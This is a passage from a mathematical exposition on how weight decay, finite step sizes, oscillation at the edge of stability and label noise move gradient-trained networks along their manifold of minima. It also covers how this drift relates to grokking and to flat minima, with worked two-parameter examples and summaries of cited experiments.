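which is gradient flow on L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖². When λ is small, the decay hardly matters while the loss is still steep. On Γ, however, −λw is the only force left. Its normal part would push the parameters off Γ, and the loss pushes them back. Nothing opposes its tangential part, so the parameters keep moving slowly along Γ.

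### The two-phase theorem

Boursier and colleagues describe this motion in the limit of vanishing decay, from a start w₀ that does not depend on λ. They make three assumptions:

- L is definable and has three continuous derivatives, the third of them locally Lipschitz.
- Gradient flow without decay stays bounded, so it converges to Φ(w₀).
- The stationary points connected to Φ(w₀) form a smooth manifold that satisfies the Morse–Bott condition, and the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues on it are all at least some μ > 0.

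If Φ(w₀) fits the data exactly, this manifold is the connected piece of Γ that contains it.

On any fixed time interval [0, T], the trajectory with decay converges uniformly to the trajectory without decay as λ → 0. To see the second phase, we have to measure time in units of 1/λ, so let τ = λt. On any interval of τ that starts above zero, the trajectory converges uniformly to the solution of

dw/dτ = −P(w)w, starting from Φ(w₀),

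where P(w) is the projection onto the Hessian kernel at w. Since w is the gradient of ½‖w‖² and the kernel is the tangent space, this is the Riemannian gradient flow of ½‖w‖² on Γ. It always moves in the direction along Γ that reduces the norm fastest. The equation does not contain λ, so weaker decay leads along the same path at a lower speed.

### Why the loss drops out

In the new time units, the flow is

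dw/dτ = −w − (1/λ)∇L(w),

and the last term looks unmanageable as λ → 0. Boursier and colleagues therefore track Φ(w) instead of w. This is the point where the flow would end if the decay stopped now. By the chain rule,

d/dτ Φ(w) = −DΦ(w)w − (1/λ)DΦ(w)∇L(w).

The last term is zero because Φ is constant along plain gradient flow. The remaining term does not contain λ. On Γ it equals −P(w)w, because DΦ(w) is the projection P(w) there.

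It remains to show that w stays close to Φ(w). The sum L(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² never increases, so once the flow is near Γ, the excess loss stays at most of order λ. Since the loss grows at least quadratically with distance from Γ, that distance is at most of order √λ. As λ → 0, w and Φ(w) therefore have the same limit. Grönwall's inequality, which bounds how fast solutions of similar differential equations can separate, then completes the proof.

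The same inequality connects the two phases. It bounds the distance between the trajectories with and without decay by Rλte^(ct), where R bounds the size of the parameters and c is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. At t = ln(1/λ)/(2c), this bound is R√λ ln(1/λ)/(2c), which tends to zero as λ → 0. This t also tends to infinity, so by then the flow without decay is close to Φ(w₀), and so is the flow with decay. Since τ = λt tends to zero, the second phase starts from Φ(w₀) at τ = 0.

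Musat reached the same conclusion independently with a more geometric argument. Near Γ, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to Γ. The cosine of its angle with any tangent direction at the nearest point is at most a constant times the distance to Γ. During the drift, the loss gradient has to balance the normal part of the decay, so both the gradient's size and the distance to Γ are of order λ. The component of the loss gradient along Γ is therefore of order λ², which is negligible compared with the drift speed of order λ.

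### The drift in the two-parameter example

With decay, the flow for L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)² is

da/dt = −(ab − 1)b − λa, db/dt = −(ab − 1)a − λb.

Multiplying the first equation by 2a and the second by 2b and subtracting cancels the loss terms:

d(a² − b²)/dt = −2λ(a² − b²).

Under weight decay, the quantity c = a² − b², which plain gradient flow conserves, shrinks exactly as e^(−2λt). Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, derive the same identity for a larger model that contains such a product.

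Suppose the flow starts at (2, 0) with λ = 0.001. By t = 2, ab is within 0.001 of its target, but c has only fallen from 4 to 3.98 and doesn't reach 0.04 until t = ln(100)/0.002, or about 2,300. Because ab stays close to 1 after that first phase, the earlier formula for the endpoint in terms of c gives the position at every later time.

| t | c | (a, b) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.98 | (2.05, 0.49) |
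| 500 | 1.47 | (1.41, 0.71) |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | (1.14, 0.87) |
| 2,300 | 0.04 | (1.01, 0.99) |

The drift along the hyperbola ends at (1, 1), where w is perpendicular to Γ. For λ = 0.001, the exact resting point is slightly closer to the origin, at a = b = √(1 − λ) ≈ 0.9995.

The same calculation shows how the predictions of a diagonal network change. In Woodworth and colleagues' version, βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and every weight starts at α. The product uᵢvᵢ, which would stay at α² without decay, becomes α²e^(−2λt). The ratio uᵢ/vᵢ follows the same equation as before, because decay shrinks both weights by the same factor. The coefficients therefore satisfy the earlier optimality condition with αe^(−λt) in place of α. Up to an error of order λ, the network at time t has the coefficients that plain gradient flow would have selected from starting weights of αe^(−λt).

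For the constraint β₁ + 0.9β₂ = 1 and α = 1, the flow first arrives at (0.553, 0.497). When λt = 4.6, the equivalent starting weight is 0.01 and the coefficients are (0.730, 0.300). β₂ falls to 0.01 only at λt = 23, when the equivalent starting weight is about 10⁻¹⁰. Weak decay thus leads to the minimum-ℓ1-norm solution from a start of any size, but getting close to it can take many multiples of 1/λ.

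### Two limits that do not commute

The order of the limits matters because c = 4e^(−2λt). If λ goes to zero at a fixed t, c tends to 4, and letting t go to infinity afterwards gives Φ(w₀) = (2.058, 0.486). If t goes to infinity at a fixed λ, c tends to 0, and letting λ go to zero afterwards gives (1, 1).

In general, too, a weak enough decay has no noticeable effect by any fixed time, but any fixed decay eventually has one. A real training run has nonzero λ and finite t, and how far it drifts depends on λt. With a step size of 0.01 and λ = 0.001, 10,000 steps of gradient descent give λt = 0.1, so the drift has barely begun. After a million steps, λt = 10, and in the two-parameter example the drift is practically over.

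### Where the drift ends

The norm falls throughout the drift, so the parameters stay bounded. They can settle only where P(w)w = 0, so that w is perpendicular to Γ. Boursier and colleagues prove a similar statement for the trajectory with decay. At its endpoint the loss gradient and the decay balance, so w = −∇L(w)/λ. The endpoint is within O(λ) of Γ, so ∇L(w) is approximately the Hessian times a small displacement from Γ. As λ → 0, w therefore approaches the range of the Hessian, which is perpendicular to Γ, so every limit of these endpoints is a stationary point of the norm on Γ.

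A stationary point need not have the least norm of all exact fits. Suppose the two-parameter model predicts (1 + a)b instead of ab. The minima again form a hyperbola, but its branches are no longer equally far from the origin. The point of least norm on the first branch is (0.380, 0.725), with norm 0.82, and on the second it is (−1.819, −1.221), with norm 2.19. A flow that arrives on the second branch stays there under weak decay, because it would have to pass through points of much higher loss to reach the first. The global minimum of the loss plus a weak ridge penalty, however, is near (0.380, 0.725).

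Boursier and colleagues prove that if the drift converges to a strict local minimum of the norm on Γ, the endpoint of training with decay tends to that minimum as λ → 0. In linear regression, Γ is flat and the norm has a single stationary point on it, X⁺y, so the drift can only converge there. The component of w in ker X shrinks as e^(−λt), and the other components settle much faster.

The theorem does not fully cover some of the most interesting cases. In diagonal networks and matrix completion, the exact fits with the smallest norm tend to be sparse or low-rank, and the minimisers may no longer form a manifold at such points. Boursier and colleagues' result describes the drift only while it stays away from these singular points. Whether the trajectory converges to them is an open problem in their framework.

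### Grokking as drift along Γ

Grokking is a jump in test performance long after a model has fitted its training data. Researchers first described it in a small transformer trained with weight decay on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). The two-phase theorem does not cover performance on new data, but it offers an explanation of grokking if Φ(w₀) predicts poorly on new data and the points of lower norm on Γ predict better. In the two-parameter example, every point of Γ gives the same predictions, so the drift from (2.058, 0.486) to (1, 1) cannot improve them.

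Boursier and colleagues tested the explanation on matrix completion. They generated a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3, revealed half of its entries at random, and fitted a product UVᵀ in which U and V have ten columns each. A 20 × 20 matrix of rank 10 has 300 degrees of freedom, so the 200 known entries leave many exact fits. They drew the initial weights from a standard normal distribution and trained for ten million steps of size 0.01 with λ = 0.001. By about t = 1 the training loss was low, but the singular values of UVᵀ were large and the test error was high. From about t = 100 all but three singular values began to shrink, and by about t = 10,000 the product matched the hidden matrix. The drift favours low rank because it lowers ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²), whose smallest possible value for a given product is the product's nuclear norm. Their proof that the minima form a manifold does not cover this experiment,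 because it requires U and V to have 40 columns and excludes singular matrices.

They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a curve made of three ReLUs. The inputs lay between −2 and 2, the initial weights had variance 4, and λ was 0.001. The network had almost fitted the points by t = 1, but its predictions between them were poor. The norm started falling around t = 1/λ = 1,000, and at t = 100,000 the network still fitted the points and followed the true curve much better. ReLU networks are not smooth, so the theorem does not cover this case.

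Their third test used a diagonal network with 61 sine, cosine and constant features and 12 training points. The target used only three of the features. With λ = 0.0001, the network fitted the data by t = 100 and reached zero test loss by about t = 100,000, when λt = 10.

Musat measured the direction of the drift in five two-layer ReLU networks with 128 hidden units. The networks learned addition modulo 11 from all but seven of the unordered pairs of numbers, with a step size of 1 and λ = 0.0001. To estimate the predicted direction at each step, Musat ran 100 steps without decay to get close to Γ, then projected −w onto the null space of the Jacobian there. The actual updates, measured over ten steps at a time, agreed best with this direction during the grokking stage. The accuracy curves are coarse because the test set had only seven pairs, but the comparison of directions does not depend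 on the test set.

A second experiment removed the first phase. Musat simulated only the first layer of a network learning addition modulo 37, and at every step set the second layer to the least-norm weights that fit the training data exactly, so training loss was zero throughout. The first layer moved down the gradient of the total squared norm. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, while the first layer's weights arranged the numbers in circles, as in networks that grok in ordinary training. Norm reduction among exact fits is therefore enough to produce late generalisation in this task, although the simulation follows an approximate path along Γ, not the one in the theorem.

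### How long the delay lasts

If drift causes the delay, the delay should be roughly proportional to 1/λ. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) reports a sweep over λ on addition modulo 97, with ten runs per value.

| λ | Runs that generalised | Average steps until they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 |
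| 2 | 3 of 10 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 of 10 | – |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 cut the time by a factor of six, somewhat less than predicted. At λ = 0.01 the paper's measure of the weight norm had fallen by only 19%, compared with 86% at 0.1, so those runs had probably not drifted far enough. At the largest λ, the decay is too strong for the small-λ theory to apply.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) finds that, in a fixed setting, networks generalise when their norm falls to a particular value. At λ = 3 this value was about 49 across a tenfold range of learning rates, although the time to reach it varied sevenfold. The value depends on the setting, and was higher at smaller λ (55 at λ = 1 and 63 at λ = 0.3) and for larger moduli.

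Kim (2026), in *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, points out that only part of the drift can affect test performance, because some directions in the Hessian kernel leave the function unchanged for every input. Kim proves that in linear models trained with step size η, weak weight decay λ and momentum m (the fraction of the previous step added to each new one), the component that affects predictions on new data shrinks by a factor of e every (1 − m)/(ηλ) steps. In modular addition, the measured grokking delay was almost exactly proportional to this quantity, with a slope of 1.01 on logarithmic axes.

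The formula assumes that the decay is part of the gradient, so momentum accumulates it. Many optimisers instead apply decay directly to the weights. The time is then about 1/(ηλ) for any m, which is ten times longer than the formula gives when m = 0.9. Kim's theory also predicts a smooth decline in test loss, so it does not explain why accuracy often rises abruptly.

### Speeding up the drift

Muscarnera, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization*, built an optimiser on the two-phase picture. It first fits the data without decay, then switches on decay together with a carefully chosen momentum. If the loss near Γ is quadratic, each component z of w in the Hessian kernel behaves like a damped spring:

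z″ + γz′ + λz = 0.

With too little friction γ the spring oscillates, and with too much it returns slowly. It returns fastest without oscillating when γ = 2√λ, which corresponds to m = 1 − 2√(ηλ). The number of steps then grows like 1/√(ηλ) instead of 1/(ηλ). For η = 0.01 and λ = 0.001, these expressions are about 316 and 100,000. The argument treats Γ as flat, so it holds only locally on a curved Γ.

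The table compares the optimiser with Adam, AdamW, Muon and plain stochastic gradient descent. It gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs for the synthetic tasks and five for the two gene-expression data sets.

| Task | New optimiser | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | 95.1 | 70.1 |
| Binary addition | 89.5 | 82.9 |
| Sparse parity | 89.1 | 69.6 |
| Linear model, two subspaces | 79.7 | 79.5 |
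| Leukaemia | 80.3 | 57.2 |
| Kidney cancer | 97.5 | 89.9 |

On handwritten digits, the advantage was largest with ten examples per class and shrank as that number rose to 50. This fits the theory, because with more data there are fewer exact fits to choose from.

The comparison is weaker evidence of how the optimiser would do against well-tuned decay. AdamW, which applies decay directly to the weights, scored 0% on modular addition. But with the learning rate of 0.001 and decay of 0.00001 listed for that task, the decay timescale 1/(ηλ) is 100 million steps, far longer than the 10,000 epochs of training allowed, so AdamW ran almost as if it had no decay. In language models with 14 and 38 million parameters, the new optimiser's second phase reduced the validation loss only slightly. Adam sometimes reached a lower norm in these models but a worse validation loss, so Muscarnera and colleagues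 conclude that norm is a less direct guide to performance there.

### Late generalisation without decay

Drift under weight decay cannot be the only cause of grokking, because several studies have observed grokking without decay. In classification with a logistic loss, where the flow has no endpoint, the predictions can keep changing long after every training example is correctly classified. According to Boursier and colleagues, the transition without decay tends to be much later and less sharp than with it. They knew of no regression task in which grokking occurs without decay.

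Gning and Dohmatob give an example with a squared loss and λ = 0. Each label is 1 or −1, and the input contains one reliable feature, equal to the label times a small number ε, and many noise features. The model learns the reliable feature through a product of two weights, uv, and each noise feature through a single weight. The noise weights adjust quickly, while uv takes time of order 1/ε to grow. With 400 examples and 395 noise features, the model classified the training data well early on but reached 95% test accuracy only much later.

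This does not quite contradict Boursier and colleagues. With fewer noise features than examples, the noise features alone cannot fit the labels exactly, so the training loss reaches zero only after the model has learned uv. Training accuracy was high early, while the flow was still approaching Γ, so the delay came from this slow approach rather than from drift along Γ.

In the same model, decay can also prevent generalisation. For a given value of the product εuv, the minimum penalty on u and v is λ/ε times the size of that product, so the penalty is larger when the feature is weaker. With ε = 0.01 and 360 noise features, λ = 0.001 was enough to keep test accuracy below 95% throughout training. If there are more noise features than examples and ε is small, the model can fit all the labels at a lower norm with noise than with the reliable feature. The drift then shrinks uv to zero, and test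 accuracy ends at chance level, 50%.

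## Does gradient flow prefer flat minima, and what do finite steps add?

A minimum is flat if the loss curves only weakly around it, so that its sharpness S(w) is small. In the two-parameter example, the sharpness on Γ is a² + b², which is also the squared norm, so weak weight decay leads to the minima with the smallest norm, which are also the flattest. Plain gradient flow does not drift along Γ, and its endpoint can be arbitrarily sharp.

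In terms of the conserved quantity c = a² − b², the sharpness at an exact fit is

S = √(c² + 4a²b²) = √(c² + 4).

The starting point therefore determines the sharpness of the endpoint. Gradient flow from (2, 0) ends at a minimum with sharpness 4.47, and flow from (4, 1) ends at one with sharpness 15.1. It reaches the smallest possible sharpness, 2, only if it starts with |a| = |b|. In general, every point of Γ, however sharp, has its own fibre of starting points that flow to it.

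An apparent preference for flat minima often comes from the starting distribution. If a and b start as independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the average of c² is 4σ⁴. With σ = 0.1, |c| is typically about 0.02 and the sharpness is within about 0.0001 of its minimum. With σ = 3, |c| and the sharpness are both typically about 18.

### Balanced starts in deep linear networks

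*Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima* (Marion and Chizat, 2024) proves a similar result for networks that multiply the input by L weight matrices in turn and have one output. These networks have arbitrarily sharp minima, because multiplying one matrix by a large number and dividing the next by the same number leaves the function unchanged. But the sharpness of their minima has a positive lower bound. With one weight per layer and the loss ½(w₁w₂…w_L − 1)², the sharpness at an exact fit is the sum of 1/wᵢ² over the layers. The product of the weights is 1, so this sum is at least L, with equality when every weight is 1 or −1. For matrices, the smallest possible sharpness also grows in proportion to depth.

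Marion and Chizat show that if the data determine a single best linear predictor, gradient flow from a small initialization converges to a minimum at most 4Λ/λ times as sharp as the flattest one. Here Λ and λ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the input covariance. The bound does not depend on the network's width or depth.

The proof uses the conserved differences between neighbouring layers, the matrix version of a² − b². Let ε measure the squared size of the starting weights. Conservation implies that the squared largest singular values of any two layers never differ by more than ε, and that the squares of each layer's other singular values add up to at most ε. At the end of training, every layer is therefore close to rank one, all layers have nearly the same norm, and the top singular vectors of neighbouring layers nearly align. The norms are then about as small as the right predictor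 allows, which keeps the sharpness low.

The proof applies only to a very small initialisation. With ten layers, ε can be at most about 0.00001. Marion and Chizat prove a similar bound for residual networks, in which each weight matrix starts near the identity. These weights are not small, but the layers start with nearly equal norms and stay that way.

So the flow preserves the balance of the initial weights, and it would also preserve an imbalance. With three or more layers, sharpness rises during training from close to zero at a small initialisation to at least order L. The bound is loose when the inputs are highly correlated. If Λ/λ = 1,000, it allows an endpoint 4,000 times as sharp as the flattest minimum.

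### What one step of gradient descent does to a² − b²

Gradient descent with step size η replaces (a, b) with

a′ = a − ηrb, b′ = b − ηra, where r = ab − 1.

When we square both and subtract, the terms linear in η cancel:

a′² − b′² = (a² − b²)(1 − η²r²).

This identity is exact for any step size. Gradient flow conserves c, but each gradient descent step shrinks |c| if c and r are nonzero and η|r| < √2.

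When η is small, gradient descent removes a total fraction of c of order η, because training for a fixed time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η and each step removes a fraction η²r². From (2, 0), the integral of r² over the whole flow is about 0.12, so gradient descent with a small η removes a fraction of about 0.12η. As η goes to zero, the endpoint tends to Φ(w₀).

The table shows the results of gradient descent from (2, 0) with larger steps. The last column gives the highest sharpness at which a minimum is stable, a limit explained below.

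| η | Final c | Endpoint | Sharpness | 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradient flow | 4 | (2.058, 0.486) | 4.47 | – |
| 0.01 | 3.995 | (2.057, 0.486) | 4.47 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 3.94 | (2.044, 0.489) | 4.42 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 3.06 | (1.832, 0.546) | 3.65 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.11 | (1.029, 0.972) | 2.00 | 3.33 |

With η = 0.6, the second step starts from (2, 1.2), where the model predicts 2.4 instead of 1. Errors this large make η²r² large, so six steps remove nearly all of c.

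### The stability limit

Near a minimum, a gradient descent step multiplies a small displacement along the top eigenvector by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so the displacement changes sign and grows at every step. Gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum sharper than 2/η unless it starts with exactly no component in the unstable direction. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) points out that such starts have probability zero under any typical random initialisation.

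For η = 0.6 the limit is 3.33. Since S = √(c² + 4), gradient descent cannot settle where |c| = |a² − b²| exceeds about 2.67, which includes the flow's endpoint from (2, 0). For η = 0.4 that endpoint would be stable, but gradient descent still ends elsewhere in the table because c shrinks on the way.

If the step size η is above 1, even the flattest minima are unstable. Marion and Chizat found the same cutoff in experiments with deep linear networks, where training failed once 2/η fell below the smallest possible sharpness. For step sizes below the cutoff, small initialisations all led to about the same low sharpness. Larger initialisations led to sharper minima, until the sharpness levelled off at 2/η.

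*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reported that in ordinary neural networks, too, the sharpness tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit, 2/η, and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run. With small enough steps, the sharpness never reaches the limit.

Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, offers an explanation based on an exact formula. Let dₖ be the k-th step and qₖ a weighted average of the curvature along it. Then

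L(wₖ₊₁) − L(wₖ) = −½‖dₖ‖²(2/η − qₖ).

Summed over training, the left side is the total change in the loss, which stays bounded if the loss does. If the sum of the squared step lengths grows without limit, the average curvature weighted by squared step length must therefore tend to 2/η.

Litman concludes that training is forced towards the limit wherever it starts. But the argument is much weaker when training converges quickly, because the squared step lengths then have a finite sum. For small η, this sum is about η times the total fall in the loss. Litman's lower bound on the highest curvature reached is then close to zero, so it doesn't explain why the sharpness would rise. Cohen and colleagues say the initial rise is still unexplained.

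### The sharpness of the gradient-flow solution

During these oscillations, the sharpness at the current parameters, S(w), is erratic. Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues (2023), in *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions*, found a steadier quantity, S(Φ(w)), the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current parameters. If gradient descent converges, S(Φ(w)) and S(w) become equal.

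In the two-parameter example, S(Φ(w)) = √(c² + 4), so by the identity above it never increases while η|r| is at most √2. Kreisler and colleagues prove a similar result for scalar networks of any depth, which have one weight per layer. Here r is the product of all the weights minus 1, and a step multiplies wᵢ² − wⱼ² by 1 − η²r²q², where q is the product of the other weights. The layers therefore become more balanced unless the step is too large.

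The theorem requires the start to meet these conditions:

- S(Φ(w)) is at most 2√2/η.
- For some B > 1, the product of the weights is between 0 and B.
- One step of gradient descent from any point with the same flow endpoint and a product in that range gives another product in that range.

All later iterates then meet the conditions too, and S(Φ(w)) never increases. A second theorem applies once S(Φ(w)) falls below the limit. If S(Φ(w)) equals (2 − δ)/η, with δ at most 0.4, and the loss is at most δ²/200, then gradient descent converges and the final sharpness is at least (2 − 2δ)/η. The condition on the loss matters. In the run above with η = 0.6, the errors were still large when S(Φ(w)) crossed 3.33, and the sharpness ended at 2.00.

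Beyond scalar networks, they ran gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, where S(Φ(w)) is easy to compute, using 50 random data sets and two step sizes for each. S(Φ(w)) fell in about 78% of roughly 70,500 steps, and no increase was larger than about 0.1% of 2/η. They also trained a fully connected network and two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet20, on subsets of CIFAR-10. Every 100 steps, they solved the gradient flow numerically from the current weights until the loss was almost zero. S(Φ(w)) decreased to about 2/η in all three networks, apart from an occasional slight rise early on. Solving the flow took so much computation that they used only 1,000 images, and 100 for ResNet20.

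*A Minimalist Example of Edge-of-Stability and Progressive Sharpening* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the monotonicity result to a network with two inputs and one hidden neuron. One input determines the target, and the other is irrelevant but has much larger variance. The weight on the irrelevant input oscillates and causes the spikes in the loss, while the weight on the relevant input grows steadily.

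Liu, Zhang and colleagues study the sharpness at the iterates themselves, which Kreisler and colleagues' theorem does not cover. They prove that in their model this sharpness rises past 2/η and then falls back, and that in the long run it is at most slightly above 2/η. The proof requires a restricted set of starting points and an upper bound on the size of the oscillating weight.

### Why oscillation lowers sharpness

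The scalar proofs rely on special algebra, but a Taylor expansion suggests a general mechanism. Suppose gradient descent oscillates around a point w̄, with displacement xu along the top eigenvector u. To third order in the loss,

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS(w̄)u + ½x²∇S(w̄).

The middle term averages out because x changes sign at almost every step, but the last term remains because x² is always positive. On average, gradient descent therefore moves down the gradients of both the loss and the sharpness, and larger oscillations strengthen the pull towards lower sharpness.

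Cohen and colleagues turn this into a differential equation for the averaged path, which they call a central flow. While the sharpness is at the limit 2/η, they choose the average of x² that keeps it there. The faster the loss gradient alone would raise the sharpness, the larger the oscillations have to be. The derivation is informal, but the central flow accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several practical networks trained on the full data set.

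An older correction to gradient flow adds η/4 times the squared length of the gradient to the loss. In the two-parameter example, this makes c shrink at the rate ηr²c, which matches the exact identity to first order. Cohen and colleagues find that on neural networks the correction helps slightly while training is stable but fails at the edge of stability, where most of the difference between gradient descent and gradient flow arises.

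With ordinary gradient descent, the oscillations die out once the sharpness is below 2/η, and the drift along Γ stops. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (Arora, Li and Panigrahi, 2022) analyses two variants that keep oscillating. One is normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that every step has length η. The other is gradient descent on √L, whose gradient does not vanish near Γ.

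For normalised gradient descent, let g be the gradient divided by its length, and expand Φ to second order in the step:

Φ(w − ηg) − Φ(w) ≈ −η DΦ(w)g + (η²/2) D²Φ(w)[g, g].

The first term is zero because Φ is constant along gradient flow. Near Γ, g aligns with the top eigenvector, up to sign. The second derivative of Φ in that direction is −½P∇log S, where P projects onto the tangent space of Γ. Each step therefore moves Φ(w) by about −(η²/4)P∇log S. As η → 0, the motion becomes a Riemannian gradient flow of log S on Γ. For gradient descent on √L, the limit is the Riemannian gradient flow of S, at a different speed.

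The iterates reach the neighbourhood of Γ after about 1/η steps, but the drift takes about 1/η². In the two-parameter example with η = 0.01, normalised gradient descent from (2, 0) needs about 50 steps to reach Γ and about 107,000 more to reduce c to 0.04. The theorem requires the top eigenvalue to be strictly larger than the second. It also adds occasional random perturbations of order η¹⁰⁰, which the proof needs but the experiments did not. (Noise in the gradient itself can also lower sharpness.)

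### Three regimes near the flattest minima

For ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size, MacDonald and Vidal describe the motion near the flattest minima in detail. They change coordinates so that x is the position along Γ and y is the displacement in the direction of highest curvature. In these coordinates, to leading order, a step is

x′ = x − ζy²∇S(x), y′ = (1 − ηS(x))y + y³,

where ζ is positive and the gradient is taken along Γ. Displacements in the other normal directions shrink exponentially. The first equation is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to y². In the second, 1 − ηS is close to −1, so the cubic term has the opposite sign and stops the oscillation from growing without limit.

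What happens next depends on how η compares with 2/S_F, where S_F is the sharpness of the flattest minima nearby. In the two-parameter example S_F = 2, so the critical step size is 1.

If η is below the critical value, the oscillations may grow at first, but they soon shrink exponentially and the drift stops. Gradient descent then ends at a minimum that is not quite the flattest, unless it started at the same position along the manifold as a flattest one. At exactly the critical value, the oscillations shrink only like 1/√k after k steps, slowly enough for the drift to reach the flattest minima. In the example with η = 1 and a = b near 1 at the start, each weight is still about 0.0025 from 1 after 10,000 steps.

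When the step size is slightly above the critical value, gradient descent approaches a cycle of two points on either side of a flattest minimum instead of converging. With η = 1.05, the iterates in the example end up alternating between a = b = 1.091 and a = b = 0.873. Litman finds that in sufficiently wide two-layer linear networks, these cycles also appear just above the critical step size, and their size grows continuously from zero as the step size increases.

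The theorems extend earlier work on models with a single scalar output and repair a flawed proof in it. They cover products of any number of matrices, provided the hidden layers are at least as wide as the output and the target has full rank and a largest singular value strictly above the second. Under these conditions the flattest minima are not isolated, because only the component that carries the largest singular value has to be balanced between the layers, and the others have some freedom. For a product of two 2 × 2 matrices, the flattest minima form a two-dimensional surface inside the four-dimensional Γ. So even a method that always found a flattest minimum would not select a unique one.

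All three theorems require a starting point close to the flattest minima. MacDonald and Vidal do not think the theorems explain the initial rise in sharpness in neural networks or the long period when sharpness stays near 2/η, except at the very end of training.

### Step rules designed to find flat minima

If oscillation causes the drift, we can choose the step sizes to keep it going. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, does this with slowly shrinking step lengths, αₖ = β/(k + 1)^(1/γ). In the two-parameter example, a normalised step of length α multiplies c by

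1 − α²/(a² + b²).

Josz's proof has 4α² in place of α², a slip that does not affect the argument. For γ ≥ 2, the sum of the αₖ² is infinite, which drives c to zero, while the shrinking steps allow the loss to go to zero as well. Josz proves that, for small enough β, the method converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every start. If the steps shrink faster, like 1/k, the sum is finite and c can stall before reaching zero. The general theory requires a suitable function that the method decreases, such as c² here. The worked examples have only two or three parameters.

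Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*, adapt the step size to the loss instead:

η = 4e^(−κL) L/‖∇L‖².

For a quadratic valley L = ½Sy², the ratio L/‖∇L‖² equals 1/(2S). Without the exponential factor, the step size would therefore be 2/S, and each step would turn y into −y. The damping constant κ > 0 makes the steps slightly shorter, so the oscillations slowly die out. For large enough κ and starts close to Γ, the paper proves that the distance to Γ shrinks like 1/√k and that the nearest point on Γ moves down the gradient of log S. The drift per step is proportional to the squared distance, or about 1/k. Because the sum of 1/k diverges, the drift is not limited to a fixed distance.

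A larger κ makes r² smaller but also makes c shrink more slowly. Near (1, 1) in the two-parameter example, r² is about 1/(2κk), and c shrinks roughly like k^(−1/(2κ)). With κ = 1, a hundred times as many steps reduce c by a factor of ten. With κ = 10, a million times as many steps only halve it. The method can also lead to a local minimum of the sharpness on Γ instead of the flattest point.

Caporali and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text for 400 steps. The sharpness started at 1,475. The values in the table are averages over three runs.

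| Method | Final sharpness | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 486 | 3.18 |
| Normalised gradient descent | 1,977 | 3.46 |
| New rule (κ = 1, capped steps) | 27 | 3.28 |

The new rule found much flatter parameters than AdamW, but with a higher validation loss. Whether flatness helps with new data is a separate question. With a looser cap on the steps, one of the three runs moved away from the pretrained weights to sharper parameters. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger language model, 500 steps of the new rule followed by 2,500 steps of Adam kept most of the gain in flatness, but test perplexity was about 1% higher than with Adam alone.

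The theory does not cover these language models, because their loss may have no minimum at finite parameters. Even with a squared loss, the effect depends on how the network is scaled. Small networks trained to imitate a fixed network became flatter under the standard scaling for the lazy regime, but consistently sharper under the mean-field scaling, which is common in studies of feature learning. Caporali and colleagues suspect that under mean-field scaling the top Hessian eigenvalues are too close together for any single direction to dominate the oscillation.

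## How does gradient noise move the selected point?

Random noise moves the parameters along Γ, as weight decay and oscillation do, even when the noise averages to zero. The simplest kind to analyse is label noise, where each step of stochastic gradient descent adds a new random error, δ or −δ with equal probability, to the target of the current example.

Suppose gradient flow takes the two-parameter model from (2, 0) to (2.058, 0.486), where the loss gradient is zero and a² − b² = 4. With label noise, the next step changes the weights by either ηδ(b, a) or −ηδ(b, a). For ηδ = 0.1, the weights move to (2.107, 0.692) or (2.010, 0.280). These two points average to (2.058, 0.486), but a² − b² is 3.96 at both, so gradient flow from either would end closer to (1, 1).

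The finite-step identity explains this. Each step multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²(r − ε)², where r = ab − 1 and ε is the label error. On average, this factor is 1 − η²(r² + δ²). Near Γ, r² averages about ηSδ²/2, where S is the sharpness, so for small η the factor is close to 1 − η²δ². With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, the model reaches Γ from (2, 0) in a few hundred steps, then takes about 184,000 more to reduce a² − b² to 0.04.

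### Why the fluctuations do not cancel

Let p be a point of Γ with Hessian H, and let z be a small displacement from p, normal to Γ. Write ∇³L[M] for the gradient of tr(M∇²L(w)) with respect to w, with the matrix M held constant. Then

∇L(p + z) ≈ Hz + ½∇³L[zzᵀ].

If z averages to zero, only the last term remains after averaging, as with the oscillations of gradient descent. The tangent part of this term pushes the parameters steadily in one direction along Γ. Unlike those oscillations, which act mainly along the top eigenvector, noise can act in every normal direction at once.

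The strength of the push depends on the average of zzᵀ. Let C be the covariance matrix of the gradient noise and C_N its normal part. Each step adds η²C_N to the covariance of z, while the loss gradient removes about η times HZ + ZH, where Z is the current covariance. The two balance at Z = ηV, where

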